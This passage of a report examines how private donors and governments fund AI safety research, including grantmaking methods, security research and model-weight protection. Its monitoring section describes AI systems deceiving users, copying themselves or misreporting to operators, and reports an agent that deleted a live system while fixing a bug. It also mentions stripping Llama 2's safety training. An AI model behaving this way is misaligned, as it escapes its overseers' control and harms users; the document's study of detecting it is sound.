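Governments sometimes protect beings that can't vote, when enough voters and politicians care about them. In 2021 the British government published a review it had commissioned on whether octopuses, crabs and lobsters are sentient, and a law passed the next year recognised them as sentient. As Weisbrod's theory would suggest, the lack of public funding for AI welfare may reflect how few people currently worry about it, and could change if more people did.

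Most of this work falls outside AI safety research, but some overlaps with it. Forethought, for example, planned to study whether making deals with AI systems could reduce the risk that they try to take power.

### Theoretical alignment

Theoretical alignment research uses mathematics and conceptual argument to study how to align very capable AI systems. One question is whether a system can pursue a goal effectively and still let people correct it. The work may take many years and may never produce a method that a company can use, so reviewers have little evidence of likely results.

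Governments do fund some of this work. In Britain, ARIA is funding research on mathematical safety guarantees, and the Alignment Project has supported alignment theory and foreign teams. ARIA's programme is a gamble because, according to Casper and Mindermann, methods for giving such guarantees are not yet practical for frontier models, though further research may change that.

Other governments could fund theory through agencies like ARIA without changing their national goals. The main obstacle is therefore probably how agencies choose grants, and private money is useful mostly where governments haven't fixed that. Donors still support small projects in the area, such as those of the Corrigibility Research Fund.

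### An interim international institution

Donors could also create an institution that doesn't belong to any one government. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, propose that philanthropists fund one without waiting for governments to agree on it. It would employ 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years and cost tens of millions of dollars. The United Nations could take it over after that, or sooner.

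Most of its work would be on policy. The experts would help legislators write compatible AI laws, design a trial system for licensing AI models, and encourage standards bodies to work together. They would also develop ways to monitor AI harms, write guidelines for testing models, and give researchers access to computing power. The budget looks too small for all of this, since $30 million would provide $167,000 to $200,000 a year for each expert, which would have to cover salaries, offices, travel and any computing power the institution bought.

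Harris and Deb's main precedent is a $1 billion gift from CNN founder Ted Turner in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues from the United Nations. Turner created the UN Foundation to channel his money to UN causes, and UN officials oversaw how it was used. Another example is the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018 and 2019, second only to the US government's $893 million.

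Private donors can support an international institution, but one that depends on them may find it hard to ignore their wishes. Harris and Deb say that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical" and that the institution would need checks on its funders' power. Deb was himself a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation.

They wrote that no intergovernmental body played a role in governing AI, but the United Nations has since established a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. This weakens the case for a temporary substitute but doesn't remove it, because Chatham House finds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress.

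### Public monitoring for loss of control

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose an international organisation that would look for signs of AI systems operating outside human control. It would rely mainly on public information. They give priority to three kinds of evidence:

- conversations that users post online, in which an AI system deceives or defies them
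- internet records suggesting that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself
- differences between what a system tells its operators and what it actually does

The concern extends to ordinary workplace systems as well as dramatic escapes. In December 2025, a company gave an AI agent a routine software bug to fix at Amazon Web Services, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Testing the agent before release might not have revealed the problem, which depended partly on the environment the agent was working in.

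Bollinger and colleagues want the organisation to be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Intelligence agencies tend to watch foreign rivals, so they might miss failures at home, and vetoes could hold up a UN body. Bollinger and colleagues suggest a budget of about $50 million for the first two to three years, mostly from donors, who don't have to serve a national interest.

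They also warn that donors, though they don't answer to voters, have national ties and may share the outlook of the country they live in. Most AI safety philanthropy comes from the United States, and much of the rest from Britain. An organisation that depended on this money might concentrate on the risks, companies and officials its funders knew best. Turning to donors elsewhere would not necessarily solve the problem, because some have close links to Gulf governments, Chinese technology companies or European industrial policy.

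Bollinger and colleagues would therefore limit how much of the budget could come from any one funder or region, and add joint funding from several governments. A strict limit could be hard to meet, since Manifund expects more than half of what donors give to AI safety in 2026 to come from Coefficient Giving alone.

Private money also can't buy everything the organisation would need. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most useful evidence is in companies' internal records, which the researchers expect companies to share widely only if regulators require it. The researchers also had no confirmed case of serious loss of control to test their methods on. Donors could pay to develop the methods and find early warning signs, but governments would have to provide access to the internal records.

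Governments have begun to propose something similar. At a leaders' meeting in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international trial of AI incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Public monitoring could complement official reports by finding incidents that a company or government had failed to report.

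### Where countries already agree

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is some of the best evidence that rival countries can share research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei and staff from several national AI institutes. They agreed on priorities such as tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and safeguards for models that anyone can download. The new edition also gives more attention to helping society withstand failures, because efforts to prevent them have not been enough.

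Casper and Mindermann describe much of this work as an area of "mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by cooperating. Boeing and Airbus similarly share safety information because a crash can make people afraid to fly on either company's planes. Casper and Mindermann's list includes hardware for verifying agreements, so even research that depends on cooperation between rivals has support from experts on both sides.

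But the contributors gave their own views, and their agreement on priorities did not commit any government to fund that research. The Consensus also covers only technical research, not policy research. None of its main sections is about AI welfare or officials using AI to seize power. These topics may have been outside its scope, but experts from rival countries can agree more easily on testing models than on which of their own leaders to distrust.

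Some governments have gone further than endorsing research. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked for new institutions to set safeguards and standards. He also wanted common rules and testing standards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). International cooperation can be part of a small state's national agenda. Singapore, for example, would benefit from safety rules that it could not impose on larger countries by itself.

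### When private work conflicts with public policy

Elected governments have a strong claim to decide questions of security and diplomacy. A government might refuse to share a safety technique with a rival because of intelligence that private researchers haven't seen. Researchers who then explained the technique at an unofficial meeting would undermine a decision for which ministers answer to voters. Foreign officials might also delay an agreement if private experts seemed to offer better terms than the official negotiators. Founders Pledge asks how unofficial talks can avoid accidentally "short circuiting" official ones.

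A privately funded diplomatic channel could make taxpayers who didn't want it less safe. Weisbrod's examples don't show this kind of harm, because a taxpayer who didn't want another bridge or hospital usually loses little when a charity builds one. Voters may also have good reasons for rejecting a project, so a gap in public funding is not always a mistake.

Funders can reduce these problems by telling governments about talks in advance and by keeping sensitive techniques out of them. Verification research raises fewer concerns, as long as it doesn't expose security weaknesses, because it gives governments an option they can decline. But a government veto would defeat the purpose of research on how officials might seize power.

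### Which gaps would remain

Britain has funded speculative research and other countries could copy its methods, so the claim that governments won't fund such work is the weakest part of the argument. The claim about benefits abroad is also too broad, because Britain has funded foreign teams and a large country may gain enough from safety research to pay for it whatever happens elsewhere. The case for private money is stronger for research that requires cooperation with a rival, but mainly in the years before governments decide they want an agreement.

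The case for work outside national agendas is most convincing for research on abuses by the officials who control the funding, because a bigger budget or better peer review would not remove their conflict of interest. Public funding for AI welfare research also seems likely to stay small for some time. Whether that is a serious gap depends on how likely AI systems are to have experiences that matter, and there is no agreed way to estimate that.

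Much of this work is cheap compared with what donors already give. If the interim institution cost $50 million over three years, then it, the monitoring organisation and Forethought's request would together need roughly $40 million a year, about 2 per cent of what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Verification hardware could cost much more, and other projects would add to the total. But unless filling the gaps in national agendas costs far more than this, those gaps can justify only a small part of current private giving. The case for the rest depends on whether companies and governments spend too little on research they are willing to fund.

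## How private funders pay for what governments do not

Most of what donors give to AI safety pays for research that governments would also fund, at least in principle. Private money adds most to that research if it arrives sooner, comes in larger amounts or reaches people a public call for proposals would miss. Whether it does depends on how donors find projects and who makes the decisions.

### Projects that begin with the funder

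Research agencies usually publish a call for proposals and choose among the applicants. Coefficient Giving's staff increasingly look for important work that nobody is doing, describe an organisation that could do it, and search for someone to lead it. They then try to persuade that person to accept funding, and may change the plan to suit the founder's strengths. The gaps they have listed include tools for verifying AI treaties, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and policy advice in countries that other funders neglect.

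Private funding can be very fast. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wants to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after the first conversation. An American government agency that had to plan and budget for a new programme might need two years before it could fund any mathematicians.

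In 2026 Coefficient Giving also launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people, especially employees of the leading AI companies, to start ambitious safety organisations. It encourages its existing grantees to ask for more money, including for compute and competitive salaries. A government institute tied to civil-service pay can't easily offer such salaries.

The approach takes much more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to free up staff time for it, so researchers its staff didn't already know lost one way to reach them.

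### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a non-profit that had launched only about a month earlier. Resolution wants to find stronger reasons for confidence that very capable AI systems will behave as intended. Of the grant, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs, according to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

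The unconditional part of the $160M commitment to Resolution is alone about ten times CAISI's 2026 budget. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) compares the full sum with Elon Musk's donations to OpenAI when it started as a non-profit, which were about a quarter as large.

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist, was previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that a future AI system may give answers too complicated for people to check, which is the kind of problem Resolution wants to solve. One proposed remedy is to have two systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges, in the hope that the honest side will usually win.

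Researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. The debaters argued over physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate, and the honest debater could say only that something was wrong. Irving says nobody has a good solution yet. Resolution hopes to work out mathematically which training methods avoid such failures, and then test them in small experiments.

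An official might struggle to defend spending $160 million on Resolution, which acknowledges that every one of its research bets could fail. But Britain was already paying for similar work. The British institute's alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project. Irving and two other Resolution founders came from that institute, and more researchers from the alignment team are joining them.

The grant let people expand work they had begun inside a government, so it did not fill a gap that Britain had ignored. Their budget was about four times the Alignment Project's, and their salaries were well above those at most non-profits. The British institute lost its chief scientist and several researchers, and this harm to public research is easy to overlook.

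Resolution considered joining an AI company, which would have given it easier access to the strongest models. It stayed independent partly so that it could warn people loudly if alignment turned out to be harder than hoped. It also thinks safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. It plans to publish most of its results, so companies and governments that paid nothing could use them.

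The conditions on the last $52 million give Coefficient Giving some protection if Resolution can't hire enough people. That is a real possibility, because Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and experienced researchers are scarce. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage for other organisations, and it does not plan to train people early in their careers.

### Advice for other donors

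Wealthy people can fund AI safety without first setting up a foundation. Longview Philanthropy offers an introductory call to people who plan to give more than $100,000 a year, and suggests grants that fit their interests, location or industry. Donors can give directly to grantees or put money into one of Longview's funds and let its staff choose the grants.

After making a grant, Longview Philanthropy holds regular check-ins with the grantee. In these, its staff ask whether the grant has made the world better, how it compares with their expectations, and whether they would make it again.

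Longview Philanthropy looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, which helps widen the range of work that gets money. Its private fund for AI supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview offers its report on those grants to potential donors of more than $100,000, so most outsiders can't judge how well the grants turned out.

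### How the S-process turns judgements into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its decisions among several evaluators without requiring them to agree. Its method is called the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation). For each round, the funders choose four to twelve evaluators and keep the final say over every grant, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

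Evaluators draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good each extra dollar would do, rather than voting or proposing a fixed sum. The first dollar usually does the most good, and the value falls until more money would be useless. Software then spends each evaluator's budget a little at a time, always on the project where the next dollar would do the most good.

Suppose an evaluator has $150,000 and likes two projects. The first dollar is worth 10 points at project A and 5 points at project B. The value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000 for A and $100,000 for B. The first $100,000 all goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than 5 points. The software then splits the remaining $50,000 equally, so A receives $125,000 and B receives $25,000.

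Now suppose a second evaluator with the same budget also wants to give A its first $100,000. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, explains the cost-sharing rule in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the announcement of his new funding platform. People who want to fund the same thing split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, so each evaluator pays $50,000. The first evaluator now has $100,000 left instead of $50,000, so A ends up with $150,000 and B with $50,000.

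A funder can set the evaluators' budgets the same way, by drawing a curve for each evaluator instead of each project. If the funder trusts one evaluator most, that person's choices get money first, until another evaluator's next choice looks better.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used twelve evaluators in its 2025 round to recommend grants of Jaan Tallinn's money, with six in a main track, three in a "Freedom" track and three in a "Fairness" track. The software also created an imaginary thirteenth evaluator by averaging everyone's curves. The table shows who paid for four of the grants, as listed in SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

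| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI, a safety research lab | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| METR, which tests what AI models can do | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |

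These figures don't show how much each group liked a project. The main evaluators may have given MIRI little because the Freedom evaluators had already given it most of the money it could use.

The funder's view of the evaluators can greatly affect how much money they direct. SFF had expected the Freedom evaluators to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million, while the Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million. The whole round came to $34 million, above SFF's forecast of $10 million to $20 million.

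Under the S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to fund a project. This suits research that combines several fields or divides experts, which may do badly when reviewers' scores are averaged. But one mistaken evaluator can also fund something harmful. Users of Habryka's platform, for example, cannot block one another's grants.

The method also depends on evaluators drawing curves that match their views. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by an evaluator in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the two discussed them. *SFF is very suboptimal* also complains that SFF asked evaluators to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The company that runs the process replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 and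 could divide up the detailed work.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has served as an SFF evaluator four times, takes a more favourable view in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. He still thinks the process works well overall, but says that more than 200 applications put a lot of strain on it. SFF expects evaluators to spend 30 hours on a round, and he has sometimes spent several times that.

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, uses the same basic method but lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. It is meant to run four rounds a year. Evaluators normally receive 2 per cent of the money funders give on their advice. This pays them for difficult work but also rewards them for persuading funders to give more.

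### Small grants through regrantors

Manifund lets individual specialists, called "regrantors", choose which projects to fund with donors' money. Each regrantor has a budget of at least $100,000, used mostly for grants of $5,000 to $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). The 2025 regrantors included researchers at Google DeepMind and METR. A regrantor recommends a project and explains why, and Manifund then reviews the recommendation, pays the grant and publishes the reasons.

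Regranting helps people who can't easily receive a charitable donation, such as a researcher between jobs or a team that has not yet set up a legal organisation. Many donors keep their charitable money in accounts called donor-advised funds. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that to pay an individual from one, donors would first have to find a charity willing to receive the money on that person's behalf.

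By July 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000, and the whole programme had cost about 3 per cent as much as the Resolution grant. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that the programme could grow more easily than a foundation, because raising a good regrantor's budget is simpler than hiring and managing staff.

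The same article says that regrantors find good projects partly through personal contacts. This helps them act quickly, but they may overlook good researchers they have never met. Some of the money also goes to organisations that other funders already know well, such as Forethought, which received the largest grant in the 2025 programme ($200,000).

### Speed and scrutiny

Private funders vary greatly in how long they take to decide. The table compares some of them with the public agencies' own targets.

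| Funder | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Tsimerman's institute | 12 days from first conversation |
| Coefficient Giving, Resolution | Six weeks from first conversation |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Two months from deadline (planned) |
| Coefficient Giving, training and fieldbuilding | Up to three months |
| SFF, main round | Five months from deadline |
| US National Science Foundation | Up to six months for most applicants |
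| Horizon Europe | Eight months from deadline to signed grant |

The 12-day case is probably not typical, because Coefficient Giving chose to publicise it. SFF's main round takes five months to give an answer, which is hardly faster than the National Science Foundation. That figure comes from *SFF is very suboptimal*, and the company that runs the process disputed other claims in the post but not this one. The round is held once a year, so a team that just missed the deadline could wait 17 months for an answer.

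SFF can fund some applicants before its main round ends. It gives selected people budgets for "speculation grants", and they approved more than $8 million of these in April and May 2026. If a project later wins money in the main round, the speculation grant counts towards that award.

A funder can also save time by explaining less about how it chooses grants. In American programmes for homeless people, organisations applying for funding can earn points for results such as the share of clients who get health insurance. Independent judges score the applications, and the organisers publish the scores. The largest AI safety funders, however, seem to have had no comparable written criteria for most of their policy grants in 2025. Without such criteria, applicants can't tell what a funder wants, and grantmakers may favour ideas that feel familiar.

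Scoring AI safety research in this way would be much harder, because nobody can count the catastrophes it prevents. Before they see the results, private funders could still write down what they expect from each grant and what would count as failure. This would take a few hours and make their later claims of success easier to check.

### Research that governments later used

Donors sometimes pay for early work that governments later adopt. Coefficient Giving reports that national AI institutes have adopted two tests it supported. Cybench, which Percy Liang at Stanford University received support to create, measures how well AI models can hack, and LAB-Bench tests skills used in biology research.

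Governments have used some of the research that private donors support. In December 2024, the American institute reported that it had tested OpenAI's o1 model on the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, which a private grant had supported. The grant probably saved the institute time, although the institute could have built or commissioned a similar test without a donor's help. University researchers could use Cybench too.

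Coefficient Giving also paid for public data from Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power and abilities of new models. Companies often have little commercial reason to publish such data. According to Coefficient Giving, the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited Epoch's work. These citations show that officials found the data useful, but not that the data changed a decision.

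Redwood Research may be a better example of private money leading to public research. With Coefficient Giving's support, it did early work on safeguards that hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. The UK AI Security Institute now works on the same problem. If the institute took up the problem because of Redwood's results, private funding led to public funding rather than replacing it.

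Most of this evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's own appeal for new donors, where it had a strong incentive to present successes. Independent assessments of its grants are hard to find. Coefficient Giving does admit one mistake in the appeal. It had come to think that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, but was slow to act on that view. It was glad that a smaller donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some of that work.

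A fairer test would be to pick one year, such as 2019, and ask outside experts what each of that year's grants achieved. They would still have to guess what would have happened without the money, but they would at least see the failures.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious work evaluating AI safety grants. If the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 were divided equally among them, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million. Similarly, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI policy team, told job applicants in May 2026 that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

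Coefficient Giving's recent growth suggests that the shortage has held back good research. Its technical safety team tripled in about a year, and its annual grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Hazell thought each dollar still did about as much good as before. If he is right, the team had been missing good projects in 2024 because it lacked the staff to assess them. But this is a funder's judgement of its own grants. The field was also growing quickly that year, so the new staff may not explain all of the increase.

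The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, doubted that a lack of grantmakers was keeping so much money unspent. He named five organisations, including METR and the training programme MATS, that he thought could make good use of another $10 million by Coefficient Giving's own standards. SFF's part-time evaluators study applications for a month or two and then send millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

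Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It may want a larger share of its budget to come from other donors.
- Extra money might do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires.
- Coefficient Giving may have funded it recently, and can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for someone to investigate it.

He added that new staff on his team would mostly develop strategy and create new organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications.

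Only the last two reasons on the list involve a shortage of staff, so the first two would remain however many grantmakers Coefficient Giving hired. Alexander is probably right that a funder could give more to well-known groups without much extra work. In 2025, SFF's evaluators recommended $2.75 million for four of the five groups he named. Muehlhauser's reply is more convincing for organisations that don't exist yet, because part-time evaluators who review applications can't usually spend months looking for a founder.

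Other funders are also hiring. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund with part-time staff, has started a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. The new fund's head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, according to EA Funds (2026). When funders hire from one another, the total number of grantmakers stays the same.

Training new grantmakers would help more. Muehlhauser said several people who joined his team during or soon after university had directed large sums within 18 months. But he can take on only a limited number of beginners at once, because they need experienced managers, who are also in short supply.

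## Who pays for AI security research

Research on how criminals and spies might use AI for hacking can be hard to fund, even when funders have plenty of staff, because it falls between two fields with separate funders. Governments and industry paid to build cybersecurity research, while private donors paid to build AI safety research, so a project that needs people from both fields may not fit either group's budget.

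### Two fields with different funders

Cybersecurity had paying customers early because banks lose money and governments lose secrets when hackers break in. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American charity, began funding the field in 2014. Its *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* says that at the time, governments worked on national security, companies protected their own networks or built tools, and few non-profits worked on the subject.

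AI safety researchers had no such customers, because most of the harms they studied lay in the future. They depended on donors who could wait years for results. The Paris Peace Forum points out that this funding suited long-term questions, where no adversary was adapting to the research from week to week. Hackers do adapt, so a study of their methods can be out of date before it ends.

Suppose a team wants to measure how much a new model would help criminals break into hospital networks. It needs machine-learning researchers and people who have handled real break-ins. A cybersecurity agency might find the study too speculative, since the attacks haven't happened yet. An AI safety donor might like the question but have nobody able to judge whether the team's mock hospital network is realistic.

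### What researchers and funders told the Paris Peace Forum

The Forum wrote its July 2026 paper with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. They consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, starting with a meeting in Paris in February. The paper identifies five practical obstacles to work that combines AI safety and cybersecurity:

- The two communities think about threats differently. Cybersecurity researchers start from recorded incidents, and AI safety researchers from abilities that models may soon have.
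- Teams can't easily reproduce or compare one another's tests, and models soon master many of the simplified exercises.
- Developers decide which outside researchers may study their best models.
- Realistic tests need a lot of compute. Models do better when the tester can spend more, so a poorly funded team may underestimate the danger.
- Few people know both machine learning and practical security, and AI companies offer them better pay and equipment.

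The Paris Peace Forum concludes that the way funders allocate money is a bigger problem than the amount. Researchers described projects that reviewers considered too applied for a research grant but too immature for a deployment grant. Some had changed their plans to fit the available calls for proposals, although they thought other gaps were more serious. An American donor said that at least five months pass between a call and the first payment, partly because the board has to approve each grant.

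These accounts suggest that a larger budget would still miss some of this work if funders kept their current categories. But the consultation is weaker evidence that the amount of money matters less than the categories. Bigger grants would reduce at least two of the five obstacles, compute and salaries. The Forum itself also complains about the amount, putting AI investment at 400 times safety philanthropy.

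The Forum adds that almost none of the philanthropic money goes to research that combines AI and cybersecurity. That may understate the funding, because donors often count such work as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's support for the hacking test Cybench is one example.

The paper also seeks funders, inviting donors and public agencies to join INTAiC, an initiative that would agree on shared research priorities and help funders coordinate. The authors planned to present its first results at the Forum's November 2026 meeting. An organisation that offers to coordinate funders has an interest in finding that poor coordination is the main problem. The finding may still be right, but a study by someone without that interest would be more convincing.

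Some possible remedies wouldn't need a new organisation. Funders in other fields have required reviewers from different disciplines to produce a joint assessment of a proposal. Some have reserved a share of their budget for risky projects, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has drawn lots among proposals that passed a quality threshold. The Forum found no published case of a funder trying these methods for research on AI and cybersecurity. Joint assessment looks like the best fit for the hospital project, whose main difficulty is that no single reviewer understands all of it.

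### The Hewlett Foundation's exit and return

Philanthropies showed little interest in cybersecurity, and for a decade the Hewlett Foundation was the main exception. It began in 2014 with a $20 million programme, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. It soon added $15 million each for Stanford, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley. The foundation said at the time that its five-year commitment, by then $65 million, was the largest any private donor had made to the field.

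The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative had cost $163.6 million and made 344 grants by the time it closed in 2023, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). Most of the money supported policy research, university programmes and training, while governments and companies continued to pay for the technical work. The foundation had always planned to stop funding the field and hoped other donors would take over.

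Informing Change, a consulting firm that Hewlett hired, expected the university programmes to last but could not tell whether the think tanks had enough money to survive. Some of the people it interviewed thought Hewlett's large early grants had crowded out other donors, who may have assumed the field didn't need their money. These interviewees thought more donors would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners at the start.

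The evaluators also noted that few foundations will risk money on work whose results are hard to measure, so Hewlett may have had to fund it first, though the evidence is not enough to establish this. The interviews probably make the programme look better than it was, since many interviewees had received its grants.

Hewlett resumed funding in this area in 2026, announcing $10 million of exploratory grants in February and planning another $10 million by the end of the year. In July the Hewlett Foundation (2026) pledged $100 million through 2031 for a new programme on technology and security. Its priorities are to protect power grids, water systems and hospitals against attacks that use AI, to reduce the security risks of new technologies, and to support international rules for them.

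The new pledge averages $20 million a year, compared with about $16 million for the old programme. But the new pledge also covers biotechnology and quantum computing, and some of it will pay for policy work. AI security research could therefore receive less each year than cyber policy did before 2023. Even the full $20 million would equal about 1 per cent of what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

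### Canada's programme with its signals-intelligence agency

Canada's research council, NSERC, shares the cost of a grant programme with the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks. The programme pays for unclassified work that researchers can publish.

In July 2024, CSE (2024) announced the first award, which gives C$5.6 million over four years to 18 researchers at four universities. One of their aims is to train AI models when reliable data is scarce, without depending on another organisation's model that might contain hidden flaws. They are also working on making models easier to interpret and audit.

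CSE, the intelligence agency, has a lot of influence over who gets the money. Applicants first sent a three-page outline, which CSE judged partly on the project's likely effect on its own operations. Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals for scientific merit, and NSERC listed the ones good enough to fund. CSE made the final choice from that list using the same criteria as before, so it could turn down a proposal the reviewers liked if the work would help hospitals but not CSE.

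The grant also requires classified work. At least one of the lead researchers must be a Canadian citizen who qualifies for a top-secret clearance and spends two weeks or more a year at CSE in Ottawa. A team with no eligible Canadian can't apply. The team must also propose other members, including students, for classified work there. This lets CSE get to know researchers it may want to hire, and the researchers learn about problems that the agency can't describe in public.

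The programme is small, and its subject changes from call to call. The award is worth C$1.4 million a year, compared with an average of C$10 million for Canada's AI safety institute. CSE planned four calls for proposals between 2023 and 2028, but the second was about finding patterns in unstructured data, which is useful to an intelligence agency but has little to do with AI safety. The award terms also let NSERC end a grant if the government decides that the research poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

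Even so, Canada shares more than some of its allies. A US executive order in June 2026 set up a classified process for the National Security Agency to measure the hacking abilities of frontier models, and officials share the results only when they consider it appropriate. The Paris Peace Forum reports that the German and Japanese institutes test models but do not pay for outside research. The European Commission announced new funding for AI and cybersecurity research in July 2026 but did not settle how much of it independent researchers could use.

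### What $10 million could achieve

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025) is the best available guide to the costs of different kinds of security research. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the respondents were academics, and only one gave a government as their main employer.

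The respondents chose the subjects they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the average scores for importance and tractability.

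The table compares four of the five highest-ranked areas with four security areas that scored high on importance but lower on tractability. Model weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 |
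| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 |
| Isolating models inside secure hardware | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Protecting stored model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Securing the supply of hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Controlling who and what can reach the weights | 4.75 | 2.75 |

Donors could easily afford the cheaper work. Giving $10 million to each of the 15 highest-ranked areas would take $150 million over two years, slightly less than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Most of those areas involve testing or monitoring models, which a small team with access to the models can do.

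O'Brien and colleagues think the security areas need larger, multi-year programmes, and that governments are best placed to pay for them. This is plausible, because secure chips and buildings are expensive. But their survey asked only about $10 million. A low score could mean that the sum is too small or that experts don't know how to solve the problem even with more money, so the survey can't show that $100 million would be enough.

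The scores are also rough. Most areas in the table had only three or four ratings for each question, so one different answer could move an area many places in the ranking. Researchers may have favoured their own subjects. The security experts disagreed sharply about some areas, including how important it is to protect data centres.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern when it asked experts from industry, government and non-profits to rank security projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Joint investment by governments and AI companies ranked sixth for importance, and tamper-proof hardware for storing model weights ranked eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where a free online library of security tools and advice that a few volunteers could start ranked first.

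### Protecting model weights from foreign states

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey, a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes how his research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, for a few hundred dollars. A thief could do the same to a much more dangerous model.

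The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, since victims of state hackers often don't notice, and a company that does notice may keep quiet.

The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies. Level 3 should stop moderately skilled attackers, and level 4 highly skilled ones. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states when the theft is among their top priorities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack as involving about 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

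Their draft standard would keep the company's most valuable models on a network with no connection to the internet, inside shielded buildings. It would also physically limit how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes a second. A spy who got past every other defence would still need almost four months to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. But the same limit slows the company's own work and could prevent it from training one model across several distant data centres.

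#### What the company and the public gain

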